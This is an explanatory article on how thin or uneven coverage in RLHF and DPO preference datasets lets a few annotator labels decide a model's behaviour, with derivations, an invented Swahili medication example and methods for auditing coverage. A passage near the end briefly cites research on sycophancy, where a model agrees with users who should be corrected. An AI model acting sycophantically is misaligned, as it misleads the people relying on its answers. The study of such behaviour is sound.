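# Uneven coverage in preference datasets, and how a few labels come to decide a model's behaviour

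## From a preference label to a model's behaviour

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt someone judged better, and preference data are collections of these labels. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect them because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. The person who judges the answers is called an annotator, and may be a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user. A language model that does this instead is called an AI rater. Training on preference labels, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer that annotators chose, and affects how long, cautious and agreeable its answers are.

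Preference labels rarely cover every kind of request a model will receive. Annotators may judge thousands of English requests for short pieces of writing but only a few dozen questions about drug doses in Swahili. Some annotators also label far more than others. How much these imbalances affect a model's behaviour depends on how each label influences its training.

### From a choice to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI gave the method its familiar form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word of a text, and hired 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings and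 used its scores to train the first model further. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

Suppose a parent asks in Swahili how much paracetamol to give a three-year-old. The model being trained writes two answers, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Answer A states a dose by body weight, and answer B tells the parent to ask a health worker. An annotator picks B, and the dataset gains one row with the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

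That row doesn't record whether the chosen answer is correct. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that it often isn't, and is only better than the answer beside it. The row usually omits the strength of the preference too. In Anthropic's early work, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but the developers reduced each mark to a choice between the two answers before training. An annotator who leaned slightly towards B therefore produces the same row as one who thought A would harm the child.

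The next step is the reward model, a model trained on preference labels to score answers. It is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that puts out a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule under which the chance that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

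The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the choices that annotators made come out as likely as possible. Each label contributes a penalty, the Bradley-Terry loss, and the training procedure lowers the average penalty over the whole dataset:

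loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

If the reward model scores the two paracetamol answers equally, the loss on the label is 0.69. Scoring B two points above A lowers the loss to 0.13, and scoring it two points below raises the loss to 2.13, so training on a label adjusts the reward model most when its scores contradict that label. Because the same network scores the answers to every prompt, the adjustment also changes the scores of answers to similar questions that no annotator has judged.

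### From a score to a habit

In the last step, the language model generates answers to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this step, without any human labels. The reward model's scores therefore take the place of the annotators' judgments, and where the annotators gave few labels, those scores are largely extrapolated.

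Developers limit the damage with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training maximises the average score minus β times the distance between the trained model and the starting one, where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. This problem has an exact solution:

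π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the same probability after training, and Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so training multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(gap / β), where the gap is B's score minus A's.

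Suppose 62% of annotators would prefer B, which corresponds to a gap of 0.5, and the starting model gives both answers equally often. With β at 1, the trained model would also give B 62% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds become e^5, or about 148 to 1, so the model would almost always give B. Practical training only approximates this optimum, but a small β still tends to exaggerate the majority's preference. A few labels that moved the gap from slightly above zero to slightly below it could therefore switch the model from favouring B to favouring A.

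Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model. They rearranged the solution above so that the score appears as a function of the trained model:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, which needs only the gap. What remains contains nothing except the two models' probabilities:

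loss = −log σ( β · log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) )

In DPO, each label acts directly on the language model, raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one. The developer doesn't train a separate reward model or sample new answers during training. Lambert groups DPO with other "direct alignment algorithms" that solve the same problem without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The change matters less for coverage than it seems to, because the labels still have the same gaps. The language model, instead of a reward model, has to generalise across them.

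### Where coverage can fail

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the product of three probability distributions:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(answer pair, given the prompt) × Pr(label, given the prompt and the pair)

Someone writes a prompt, one or more models produce two answers, and someone judges them. A dataset can be thin or uneven at any of these steps.

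Uneven coverage is most visible in the prompts. In the InstructGPT data, 45.6% of the customer prompts asked the model to generate text and 1.9% asked it to extract information from a text. Most prompts were in English, and the customer prompts came from people who had tried an earlier version of the model on OpenAI's testing page. Ouyang and colleagues did limit each user to 200 prompts, which kept any one customer from dominating the set.

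Even with plenty of prompts, no number of labels will show whether annotators favour secular or traditional views if both answers in every pair take the same view. Movva and colleagues call a difference that does occur between paired answers a measurable preference. They compared two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, which could measure different preferences even though their annotators had received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and its pairs differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with a sensitive topic. For Community Alignment, the researchers asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", and those pairs differed in substance, such as whether an answer mentioned the environment.

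A difference between answers is an expressed preference if it predicts which one annotators chose, but many measurable differences predict very little. In Community Alignment, annotators chose answers that stressed sustainability 34 percentage points less often than the alternatives, after Movva and colleagues controlled for length. They chose answers that made the advice depend on the user's own circumstances only 1 point more often. The two features appeared in 13% and 12% of the data, so the second result reflects divided or indifferent opinion more than a shortage of labels.

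To count examples, an auditor divides a dataset into cells, each a combination of topic, language and behaviour. One cell might hold medication questions in Swahili where one answer states a dose and the other refers the user to a health worker. Topic and language come from the prompt, and behaviour comes from the difference between the two answers. A cell can be empty because the dataset has no prompts on that topic in that language, or because none of the answer pairs for those prompts differ in that behaviour. Even when a cell has many labels, they may be evenly divided between the two behaviours.

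The three-part product has no term for the annotator, so it leaves out a fourth kind of unevenness, in who judges. The last factor is an average over annotators, weighted by how many labels each gave. Different annotators, or a different division of work among them, can produce a different majority for the same prompts and answers. Movva and colleagues found strong contrasts between datasets. On LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, answers that refused a request won 31 points less often. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected for training helpful and harmless assistants, answers that went along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing won 14 points less often. The prompts and answers also differ between the two datasets, so the contrast cannot be attributed to the annotators alone, but a developer who mixes both sources, as is common,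 may be training on contradictory labels.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and the researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. They also had people who had given no training labels judge the results, and those people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. This is reassuring about general quality, but it is weaker evidence about questions on which people disagree. They left those questions to further work.

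### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check little of this for the models that most people use. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. Vendors recruit the annotators and deliver labels in weekly batches, and a smaller contract costs around $500,000. In high-demand subjects such as mathematics and programming, buyers have to reserve labelling weeks ahead. Users also supply labels when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which is better, although some of these choices may be used only to compare models, not to train them. Other labels come from AI raters, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels is unknown for the latest models. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data together with its collection methods. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference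 are the largest recent human preference datasets that a developer has released alongside its models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 points of disclosure about their flagship models of May 2025, which newer models have since replaced. Twelve of the points concern how a developer acquired its training data, including the main sources of human-written, user and synthetic data, the instructions that data workers received, and the workers' pay and location. IBM met all twelve. Google and Meta met four each, Anthropic three, OpenAI one and xAI none. Five other points concern the make-up of the data. Eight developers met none of these, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the total size, so eleven of the thirteen published neither the mix of languages nor the mix of subjects.

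These scores cover all training data, from web pages to labels, so they measure openness about preference data only indirectly. None of the points, as Wan and colleagues define them, covers how many people gave preference labels or how evenly they shared the work, so a company could earn full marks without disclosing either. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

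### An invented dataset

Few real counts are available, so I use an invented dataset to illustrate the arithmetic. It has 100,000 comparisons, each labelled once, and 200 annotators. Twenty annotators supplied 80% of the labels, or about 4,000 each, while the other 180 supplied about 111 each.

The paracetamol label belongs to the dataset's cell of medication questions in Swahili. This cell has 40 comparisons, 0.04% of the total, each between an answer that states a dose and one that refers the user to a health worker. Three of the 200 annotators judged them, labelling 32, 5 and 3 comparisons. One person therefore supplied four fifths of the direct evidence about how the model should answer a Swahili-speaking parent who asks about a dose.

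A cell of the dataset is thin when it has so few labels, or so few annotators, that changing one or two could change what the model learns there. A few labels can also reverse the result in a near tie, where opinion is almost evenly split, however much data there is.

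## Why one label can decide where data are thin

The question about a child's paracetamol dose belongs to a cell with 40 labels in a dataset of 100,000. How much one of those labels can change the model depends on how many others bear on the same choice. This effect is easiest to calculate for a cell that shares nothing with the rest of the dataset.

### One label in an isolated cell

Suppose every comparison in a cell is between the same two kinds of answer, A and B, and the reward model has one adjustable number for the cell: the gap g between A's score and B's. Of the cell's n labels, k favour A. The total Bradley-Terry loss is

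loss(g) = −k · log σ(g) − (n − k) · log σ(−g)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when σ(g) = k/n. The predicted chance that an annotator prefers A then equals the share of labels that favour A, and solving for the gap gives

g = log( k / (n − k) )

In a cell split 600 to 400, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log 1.5, or 0.41. In a cell with a single label it is log(1/0), which is infinite, as it would be with a thousand unanimous labels. Moving the scores further apart therefore always lowers the loss slightly, so training has no natural end point. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general form of this result in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. The loss is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds of the preference, which are infinite whenever every annotator would choose the same answer.

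Developers usually discourage extreme scores with a penalty. Adding 0.05 · g² to the cell's total loss makes the answer finite. With one label for A, the slope is now zero where

σ(−g) = 0.1 · g

The solution is a gap of about 1.63, at which the model predicts A with 84% confidence. If the annotator had picked B, the gap would have been about −1.63, so changing this one label moves the gap by almost 3.3.

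In the cell split 600 to 400, the same penalty changes the gap by less than 0.0002. If one more annotator had chosen A, making the split 601 to 399, the gap would have risen from 0.405 to 0.410, or by about 0.004. This agrees with a general approximation, which comes from differentiating log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of labels for A:

change in gap from flipping one label ≈ 1 / ( n · p · (1 − p) )

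For 1,000 labels and a share of 0.6, the formula gives an effect of 1/240, or 0.0042. The label that is alone in its cell has nearly 800 times that effect. The effect also grows as the labels in a cell approach unanimity. Without the penalty, a cell with 999 labels one way and one the other has a gap of 6.9, and the gap would be infinite if the last label matched the rest.

### How policy training enlarges the gap

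Training the language model against these scores then multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(g/β), where β is the penalty strength. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1. The 600-to-400 majority then produces odds of about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 98% of the time. The lone label produces odds of about 12 million to 1, so one annotator's choice makes the model more extreme than the choices of a thousand people who leaned the same way.

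The table applies the same penalties to four cells.

| Labels for A and B | Fitted gap | A's share of outputs | A's share if one label moves from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.63 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 22 and 18 | 0.20 | 88% | 73% |
| 501 and 499 | 0.004 | 51% | 50% |
| 600 and 400 | 0.41 | 98.3% | 98.2% |

The 22-to-18 split could come from the Swahili medication cell, where A states a dose and B refers the parent to a health worker. One annotator gave 32 of the cell's 40 labels. If that person had chosen B instead of A in three comparisons, the split would be 19 to 21 and the model would state a dose 27% of the time instead of 88%.

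Flipping two labels in the 501-to-499 split reverses the majority but lowers A's share of outputs only from 51% to 49%. Near ties in large cells matter more when β is much smaller, or when someone looks only at the winner, as on a leaderboard.

### Rare comparisons and unanimous labels

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers. Answer 1 has a true score of 1 and the others have true scores of 0, so annotators prefer answer 1 to either of them 73% of the time. The dataset compares answers 1 and 2 a thousand times, but answers 1 and 3 only once. In the thousand comparisons, the share of labels for answer 1 is close to the true 73%. In the single comparison, there is a 27% chance that the annotator prefers answer 3. If that happens, the fitted score of answer 3 is infinitely far above that of answer 1, and policy training would then make the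 model give answer 3.

A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of labels above 500, there is a three-answer problem in which the fitted reward model has at least a 9% chance of being arbitrarily bad. Their construction makes the rare comparison rarer as the dataset grows, so it still occurs about once. An error becomes more likely when there are more such comparisons. If ten inferior answers were each compared with answer 1 once, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the ten labels favoured the inferior answer.

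Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO is more exposed to thin data than ordinary two-step RLHF. When all the labels on a pair agree, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, and it stays infinite when divided by β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. The optimal model therefore never gives the rejected answer, however large β is. Small samples often agree by chance. If 80% of annotators would prefer A, three labels all favour A 51% of the time, and five labels do so 33% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less because its reward models in practice stop well short of infinite scores. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this protection.

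Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared distance from a fixed target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that every pair has the same target, which weakens the training signal from easy pairs and strengthens it for hard ones. In an isolated cell, IPO multiplies the odds of A by exp((2p − 1) / 2β). With β at 0.1, a lone label produces odds of 148 to 1 and a 60% majority produces 2.7 to 1. The lone label still has the larger effect, but a developer can now reduce it by raising β. With β at 1, the model gives A only 62% of the time after a lone label.

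### Answers that the data hardly cover

A model can also learn to give answers that hardly appear in the data. Research on offline learning, in which training uses a fixed dataset, measures this problem with a coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

Here π is again the trained model, and μ(y | x) is the probability that an answer to prompt x in the dataset is y. If the trained model gives an answer half the time, and that answer makes up one in 10,000 of the dataset's answers to the same prompt, the ratio π(y | x)/μ(y | x) is 5,000. The coverage coefficient, C, is an upper limit on this ratio across all prompts and answers.

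Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used C to compare DPO with reinforcement learning. Their bounds on how far a trained model falls short of the best achievable one have the form

shortfall ≤ constant · C · √ε

where ε is the average squared error of the fitted scores over the answers in the data. The coefficient appears because an average can hide a large error on a rare answer. If ε is 0.0001, a typical score is wrong by 0.01, but an answer that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data could be wrong by a whole point. Policy training tends to select answers whose scores are too high.

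DPO needs global coverage, which means that C limits the ratio for every model that training could produce. This holds if the starting model, which also supplies the data in the analysis, gives every possible answer a probability of at least 1/C. Reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, which means that C limits the ratio for models within a certain distance of the starting model.

Song and colleagues show why with an example with three possible answers, of which the starting model gives only two. The DPO loss contains no term for the third answer, so training can shift a little probability to it from the other two without increasing the loss. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model being trained and penalises drift from the starting model on any answer it produces. This penalty gives incomplete protection, because a model can stay within a finite distance of its starting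 point and still have an exponentially large coverage ratio.

In an experiment on summarising text with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, adding a penalty on freshly sampled answers to DPO reduced the trained model's distance from its starting point from 44.9 to 27.1. It also raised the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42% to 46%.

Few datasets could satisfy global coverage. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to provide enough coverage for state-of-the-art models. Other researchers therefore look for methods that need data covering only one good model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) explains that such methods are usually pessimistic, meaning they give lower scores to options whose value is uncertain from the data.

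In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several models on separate parts of the data and favour answers on which the models agree. A label that occurs once can reach only one of those models, which limits its effect. Their guarantee against over-optimization applies to a simplified setting in which the model stores a separate value for each answer.

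None of these bounds depends on the number of annotators. C is the same whether an answer's 32 labels come from one person or from 32 people.

### When cells share features

A neural reward model has no separate number for each cell. It computes scores from features of the prompt and answer, and most features occur in many cells. Suppose the model represents the advantage of stating a dose over referring the parent with two weights:

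gap in Swahili = s + t

The weight s applies to medication questions in every language, and t applies only to those in Swahili. The English cell has 1,000 labels, 600 of them for stating a dose. The Swahili cell has one label, for the referral.

If the model has no way to represent t, the Swahili label is pooled with the English ones and the gap falls from 0.405 to 0.403. The model still predicts that a Swahili-speaking annotator would prefer the dose. If the model can represent t, and the penalty is 0.05 · t², the English labels keep s near 0.41 while the single Swahili label determines t. The Swahili gap becomes −1.47, and the model predicts the referral with 81% confidence. If the penalty on t were ten times as strong, the gap would be −0.08, close to a tie. The effect of the label therefore depends on how easily the network can form a feature that occurs only in the thin cell.

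An auditor can tell these cases apart by training the reward model with and without the cell's labels and comparing its predictions for that cell. In the example without t, the predicted chance of the referral is 40% either way, so the prediction comes from the neighbouring cell. In the example with t, the chance is 40% without the label and 81% with it, so the model has fitted the label using the thin cell's own feature. If the predictions barely differ, the auditor can also remove the neighbouring cells to see whether the prediction came from them or from what the model learned before preference training. Retraining a large model for every cell would take a lot of compute, so auditors often estimate the difference with influence functions instead.

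Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, made this comparison across PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. They trained 25 reward models on each dataset, starting from a Llama model with one billion parameters, and left each annotator's labels out of five of the 25 training sets. A label's counterfactual memorisation is the average prediction with the label minus the average prediction without it. For the Swahili label that t absorbed, it would be 0.41.

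Most labels were easy to predict even when the models had not trained on them. For unseen pairs, the models relied on general patterns, especially annotators' preference for longer answers and answers that comply with the request. Labels that contradicted those patterns, typically choices of a very short answer or a refusal, had high memorisation scores. In PRISM, models that had trained on the labels for non-English choices predicted them as well as they predicted other choices, but models that had not trained on them did substantially worse.

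In Community Alignment, the same happened with annotators who had no education beyond secondary school. They made up 14% of the annotators, and nearly all were recruited in a second round. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics, and concluded that the models were memorising a trait of this group. Without the second round, a reward model would have predicted their choices from everyone else's.

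The models memorised pairs more when the annotator had a clear preference than when the choice was close, and rarity was not the main predictor of memorisation. These results are associations, and only five models were trained without any given label, so the estimates for individual labels are noisy.

Where a cell has few labels, features common in the rest of the dataset can lead a model to score answers badly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that if most chosen answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, a Bradley-Terry model may give those features more weight even where they are irrelevant. Shared features can also determine the score of an answer that no annotator has seen. Song and colleagues give an example in which answer 2 has half the features of answer 1 and half those of answer 3. Suppose answer 1 states a dose, answer 3 refers the parent to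 a health worker, and answer 2 does some of both. If the labels put answer 2 ahead of answer 1 by 0.4, a linear model puts answer 3 ahead of answer 2 by another 0.4. That may be correct, but annotators who liked a dose with a referral might dislike a referral alone.

Little is known about how reward models represent rare cases internally. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes that the models develop distinct groups of neurons for rare cases, and that these groups receive too little training to be reliable. In Liu's error bound, one part of the extra error on rare cases shrinks with the square root of the number of rare examples, so halving that part would take four times as many examples. Liu reports no experiments.

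### Whether to fit a lone label

Because a lone label may be wrong, a developer might prefer a training method that ignores it. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao designed iterative data smoothing to do this. Each label starts as 1 or 0, depending on which answer won. After every round of training, the method moves the label part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − m) · old label + m · σ(g)

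where m is a mixing rate between 0 and 1. For a comparison with many labels, the scores change faster than the labels, so the gap approaches its true value. For a rare comparison, the scores have hardly moved from zero when the label has already drifted to one half. A label of one half favours neither answer, so the gap stays near zero.

The developer still has to stop training in time. Zhu and colleagues prove that the process settles only when the gap is zero and every label is one half, so training indefinitely would also erase what the model learned from common comparisons. They tested the method on reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, using labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgments. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, whereas the loss under smoothing kept falling. A language model trained against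 the smoothed scores also kept improving when scored by the 6-billion-parameter model.

Smoothing discards lone labels whether they are right or wrong, and in the three-answer example 73% of them would be right. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why discarding them can make a model less accurate. The theory concerns classification, such as recognising objects in images, where the data come from many subgroups of very different sizes. A dataset of n examples will contain only one example from some of these subgroups. Some of those make up about 1/n of all cases, so they are likely to come up again, while others are so rare that they hardly matter. The learner can't tell from a single example which kind of subgroup it came from, so to do well on the ones that will recur, it has to fit all the lone examples, including some with wrong labels.

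Feldman defines memorisation of an example as the probability that a model trained on it predicts its recorded label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova adapted their measure from this idea. Fitting one example helps with the rest of its subgroup if the model's predictions for them move together, which Feldman calls coupling. Coupling also means that one wrong label can cause errors on other examples in a cell with little data.

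Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, with the frequency of each subgroup inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guessed the labels of these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%. The added error falls mainly on rare subgroups, and Feldman uses this to explain why training methods that limit memorisation, for example to protect privacy, are less accurate on those subgroups.

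The argument for fitting is weaker for preference labels than for images. When labels can be wrong, Feldman multiplies the benefit of fitting by the gap between the probability that the recorded label is correct and the probability that the most likely alternative is. If 95% of people would call a picture a bird and the rest would call it a plane, that gap is 90 percentage points. If 62% of annotators would prefer a referral, it is 24 points, and in a near tie it is close to zero. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far these theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

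### How much early stopping dilutes a label

Most of the calculations above assume that training continues until the loss is as low as possible. Developers usually stop much earlier, often after one epoch, a single pass through the data, because reward models start to overfit after that. This is the main objection to saying that one label can decide a model's behaviour, and it has theoretical support. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show that if all scores start equal and training takes a single step of size α, then

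gap = α · ( net wins of A − net wins of B )

where net wins are wins minus losses. In the cell split 600 to 400, A has 200 net wins and B has −200, so the gap is 400α. A lone label produces a gap of 2α. If α is just large enough to bring the larger cell to its proper gap of 0.41, the lone label's gap is only 0.002, and policy training with β at 0.1 makes the model give A 50.5% of the time. After one step, flipping a label moves the gap by 4α in every cell, whatever its size. Labels in thin cells gain their extra influence only as training continues.

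However, an epoch consists of many steps, and measurements by Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that it has a larger effect than this. Their reward models predicted unseen choices best after one epoch, with 65% accuracy on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. The researchers trained for three epochs to study memorisation, and accuracy fell to 63% and 69%, so their results probably overstate how much a model memorises when its developer stops after one epoch. But the training loss dropped sharply at the start of the second epoch, when the models had seen each pair only once, so one exposure had already made them noticeably better at predicting those particular labels.

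Dilution may be weaker in larger models. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova found that a 3-billion-parameter model memorised slightly more than a smaller version. They trained only about 2% of each model's parameters, a technique that tends to reduce memorisation, and they draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

Early stopping nearly removes the effect of a lone label, but it leaves much of the effect of a group of labels that agree, such as those from one prolific annotator. Suppose the annotator who judged 32 of the 40 Swahili comparisons chose the referral every time, and the other eight labels split evenly. The referral then has 32 net wins. With the same α and β as before, one step of training makes the model refer the parent 66% of the time, compared with 50.5% for a lone label.

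When shared features dilute a lone label's influence, labels from other cells determine the answer. In the example without a Swahili feature, the model gives a Swahili-speaking parent a dose 98% of the time because 600 of 1,000 English labels favoured giving one. No single label decides the answer, but Swahili speakers have almost no influence on it.

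## Mapping the topics and behaviours a dataset covers

To find the thin cells in a preference dataset, an auditor has to choose the cells, assign each comparison to one, count each cell's labels, and check whether its paired answers differ in the behaviour of interest. A mistake at any step can make a thin cell look well covered.

### Choosing the cells

Twelve topics, ten languages and five behaviours make 600 cells, so a dataset of 100,000 comparisons has an average of 167 per cell, and many cells will have far fewer. Coarser cells would put the 40 Swahili questions about medication in a general health category, where thousands of English labels would hide the shortage. One compromise is to start with coarse cells and divide only those where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

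A fixed list of topics makes datasets easy to compare. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open preference datasets, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to assign each prompt to one of 12 task categories. Requests for information made up 51% of HelpSteer, 49% of UltraFeedback, 38% of TuluDPO and 37% of ORPO. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up 2% to 6% of these four datasets. The fifth dataset contained only programming.

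A topic's share of a dataset can be misleading when datasets differ in size. Mathematics made up 29% of ORPO and 17% of TuluDPO, but Djuhera and colleagues report that TuluDPO gave better results in mathematics. They suggest that the number and quality of examples matter more than their share, though their evidence is mixed. A Llama model scored 22.7% on the MATH benchmark after training on TuluDPO and 20.4% after training on ORPO. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 79.5% with TuluDPO and 82.0% with ORPO.

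Sorting conversations by general topic may also fail to separate the cases that matter for a particular behaviour. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, defining it as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. Whether agreement is sycophantic depends on the user's claim, so they divided conversations by whether the claim was valid, contested, unsupported or false, and by its subject, such as facts, morals or the user's own work.

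### Assigning prompts to topics

If the auditor has no list of topics, clustering can suggest one. A language model first turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The most common clustering method, k-means, then divides the prompts into a set number of groups, adjusting them to reduce the total squared distance between each prompt and the centre of its group.

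This objective tends to hide rare topics. If two groups of a and b prompts have centres a distance d apart, merging them increases the total by

extra error = d² · a · b / (a + b)

K-means clustering can hide a rare topic because it minimises the total squared distance between prompts and their cluster centres. Merging 40 prompts about medication into a cluster of 4,000 about something else adds about 40d² to that total, where d is the distance between the centres of the two topics. Splitting a different cluster of 4,000 into two equal halves reduces the total by 1,000 times the squared distance between the centres of the halves. The merge and the split together therefore lower the total even if the halves are only a fifth as far apart as the merged topics. Asking for more clusters helps, but many of the new ones will be subdivisions of common topics. Searching for a rare topic by its vocabulary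 is often more reliable.

Clusters can also reflect wording more than subject. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) tried to avoid this in 140,000 LMArena comparisons by having GPT-5 mini write a short English description of each prompt's topic and clustering the descriptions. Language models and researchers then arranged the clusters into a three-level hierarchy. Using one language for the descriptions should help group Swahili and English questions about medication together, but the auditor then has to record each prompt's language separately because the clusters no longer show it.

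A classifier needs a list of categories and some examples that people have sorted by hand. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of human values from the literature in philosophy and the social study of technology. Five researchers then sorted 6,501 conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset into these categories. They put 2,403 conversations under seeking information for an immediate use, 1,999 under wisdom or knowledge, and 203 under justice and the rights of humans and animals. On a trial set of 200 conversations, the researchers' agreement was 0.85 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

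Obi and colleagues trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on these examples and used it to classify three whole datasets. People who checked 500 of its decisions agreed with 84% of them. Its accuracy varied between values, as measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most examples of a category and makes few false identifications. It scored 0.81 to 0.88 on five of the values but only 0.63 on empathy and helpfulness and 0.65 on well-being and peace.

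Obi and colleagues attribute the low scores to a shortage of examples, but justice and rights had the highest score with about half as many examples as either weak category. Overlap between categories may be a better explanation. For example, the researchers classed a question about the fastest way to lose ten pounds under well-being, although it could as easily be a request for information.

Even an accurate classifier can badly miscount a rare topic. Suppose a dataset of about 100,000 prompts has 40 Swahili medication questions, and a classifier finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It will flag 36 of the 40 and about 1,000 other prompts, so a cell that appears to have more than 1,000 labels really has 40. An auditor can catch this by reading a sample of the flagged prompts.

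In HH-RLHF, the classifier assigned 1.76% of both the chosen and the rejected conversations to justice and rights. The other shares that Obi and colleagues report also barely differed between the two groups. They had classified whole conversations, and the two versions of a conversation are mostly identical until the final answer. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so in longer conversations it may have missed the answer the annotator was judging. These counts show what people talked about, but are weak evidence of which values the annotators favoured. They still reveal large gaps in coverage. In WebGPT Comparisons, a dataset of questions and answers from OpenAI, justice and rights made up 0.04% of 19,578 texts, or about eight.

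### Counting labels without counting twice

Open datasets often contain the same prompt several times, sometimes because developers have combined overlapping sources. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) used a test set of 22,561 pairs that contained only 12,554 distinct prompts, not counting differences in capitalisation and spacing. Before prompts that also occurred elsewhere in the paper's data were removed, 89% of the pairs in this set came from two versions of one dataset, UltraFeedback.

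Two pairs can have the same prompt but different answers, so an auditor should count distinct prompts, distinct pairs and labels separately. Exact text matching will still miss paraphrases and translations.

The format of a dataset can also inflate the label count. In Community Alignment, annotators choose the best of four answers, and researchers often convert each choice into three pairs by matching the winner with each of the other answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues turned 10,964 choices into 32,891 pairs this way. An auditor who counted pairs would record 30 labels for a cell in which people had made ten decisions.

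### Checking whether the answers differ

A cell can have hundreds of labels and still contain little information about a behaviour, because in most pairs both answers show it or neither does. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs as helpful or not, and harmless or not. In 73% of the pairs, these labels gave no reason to prefer either answer. Yes-or-no labels miss differences in how helpful two helpful answers are, but when the researchers read pairs themselves, they also found the two answers indistinguishable in many of them.

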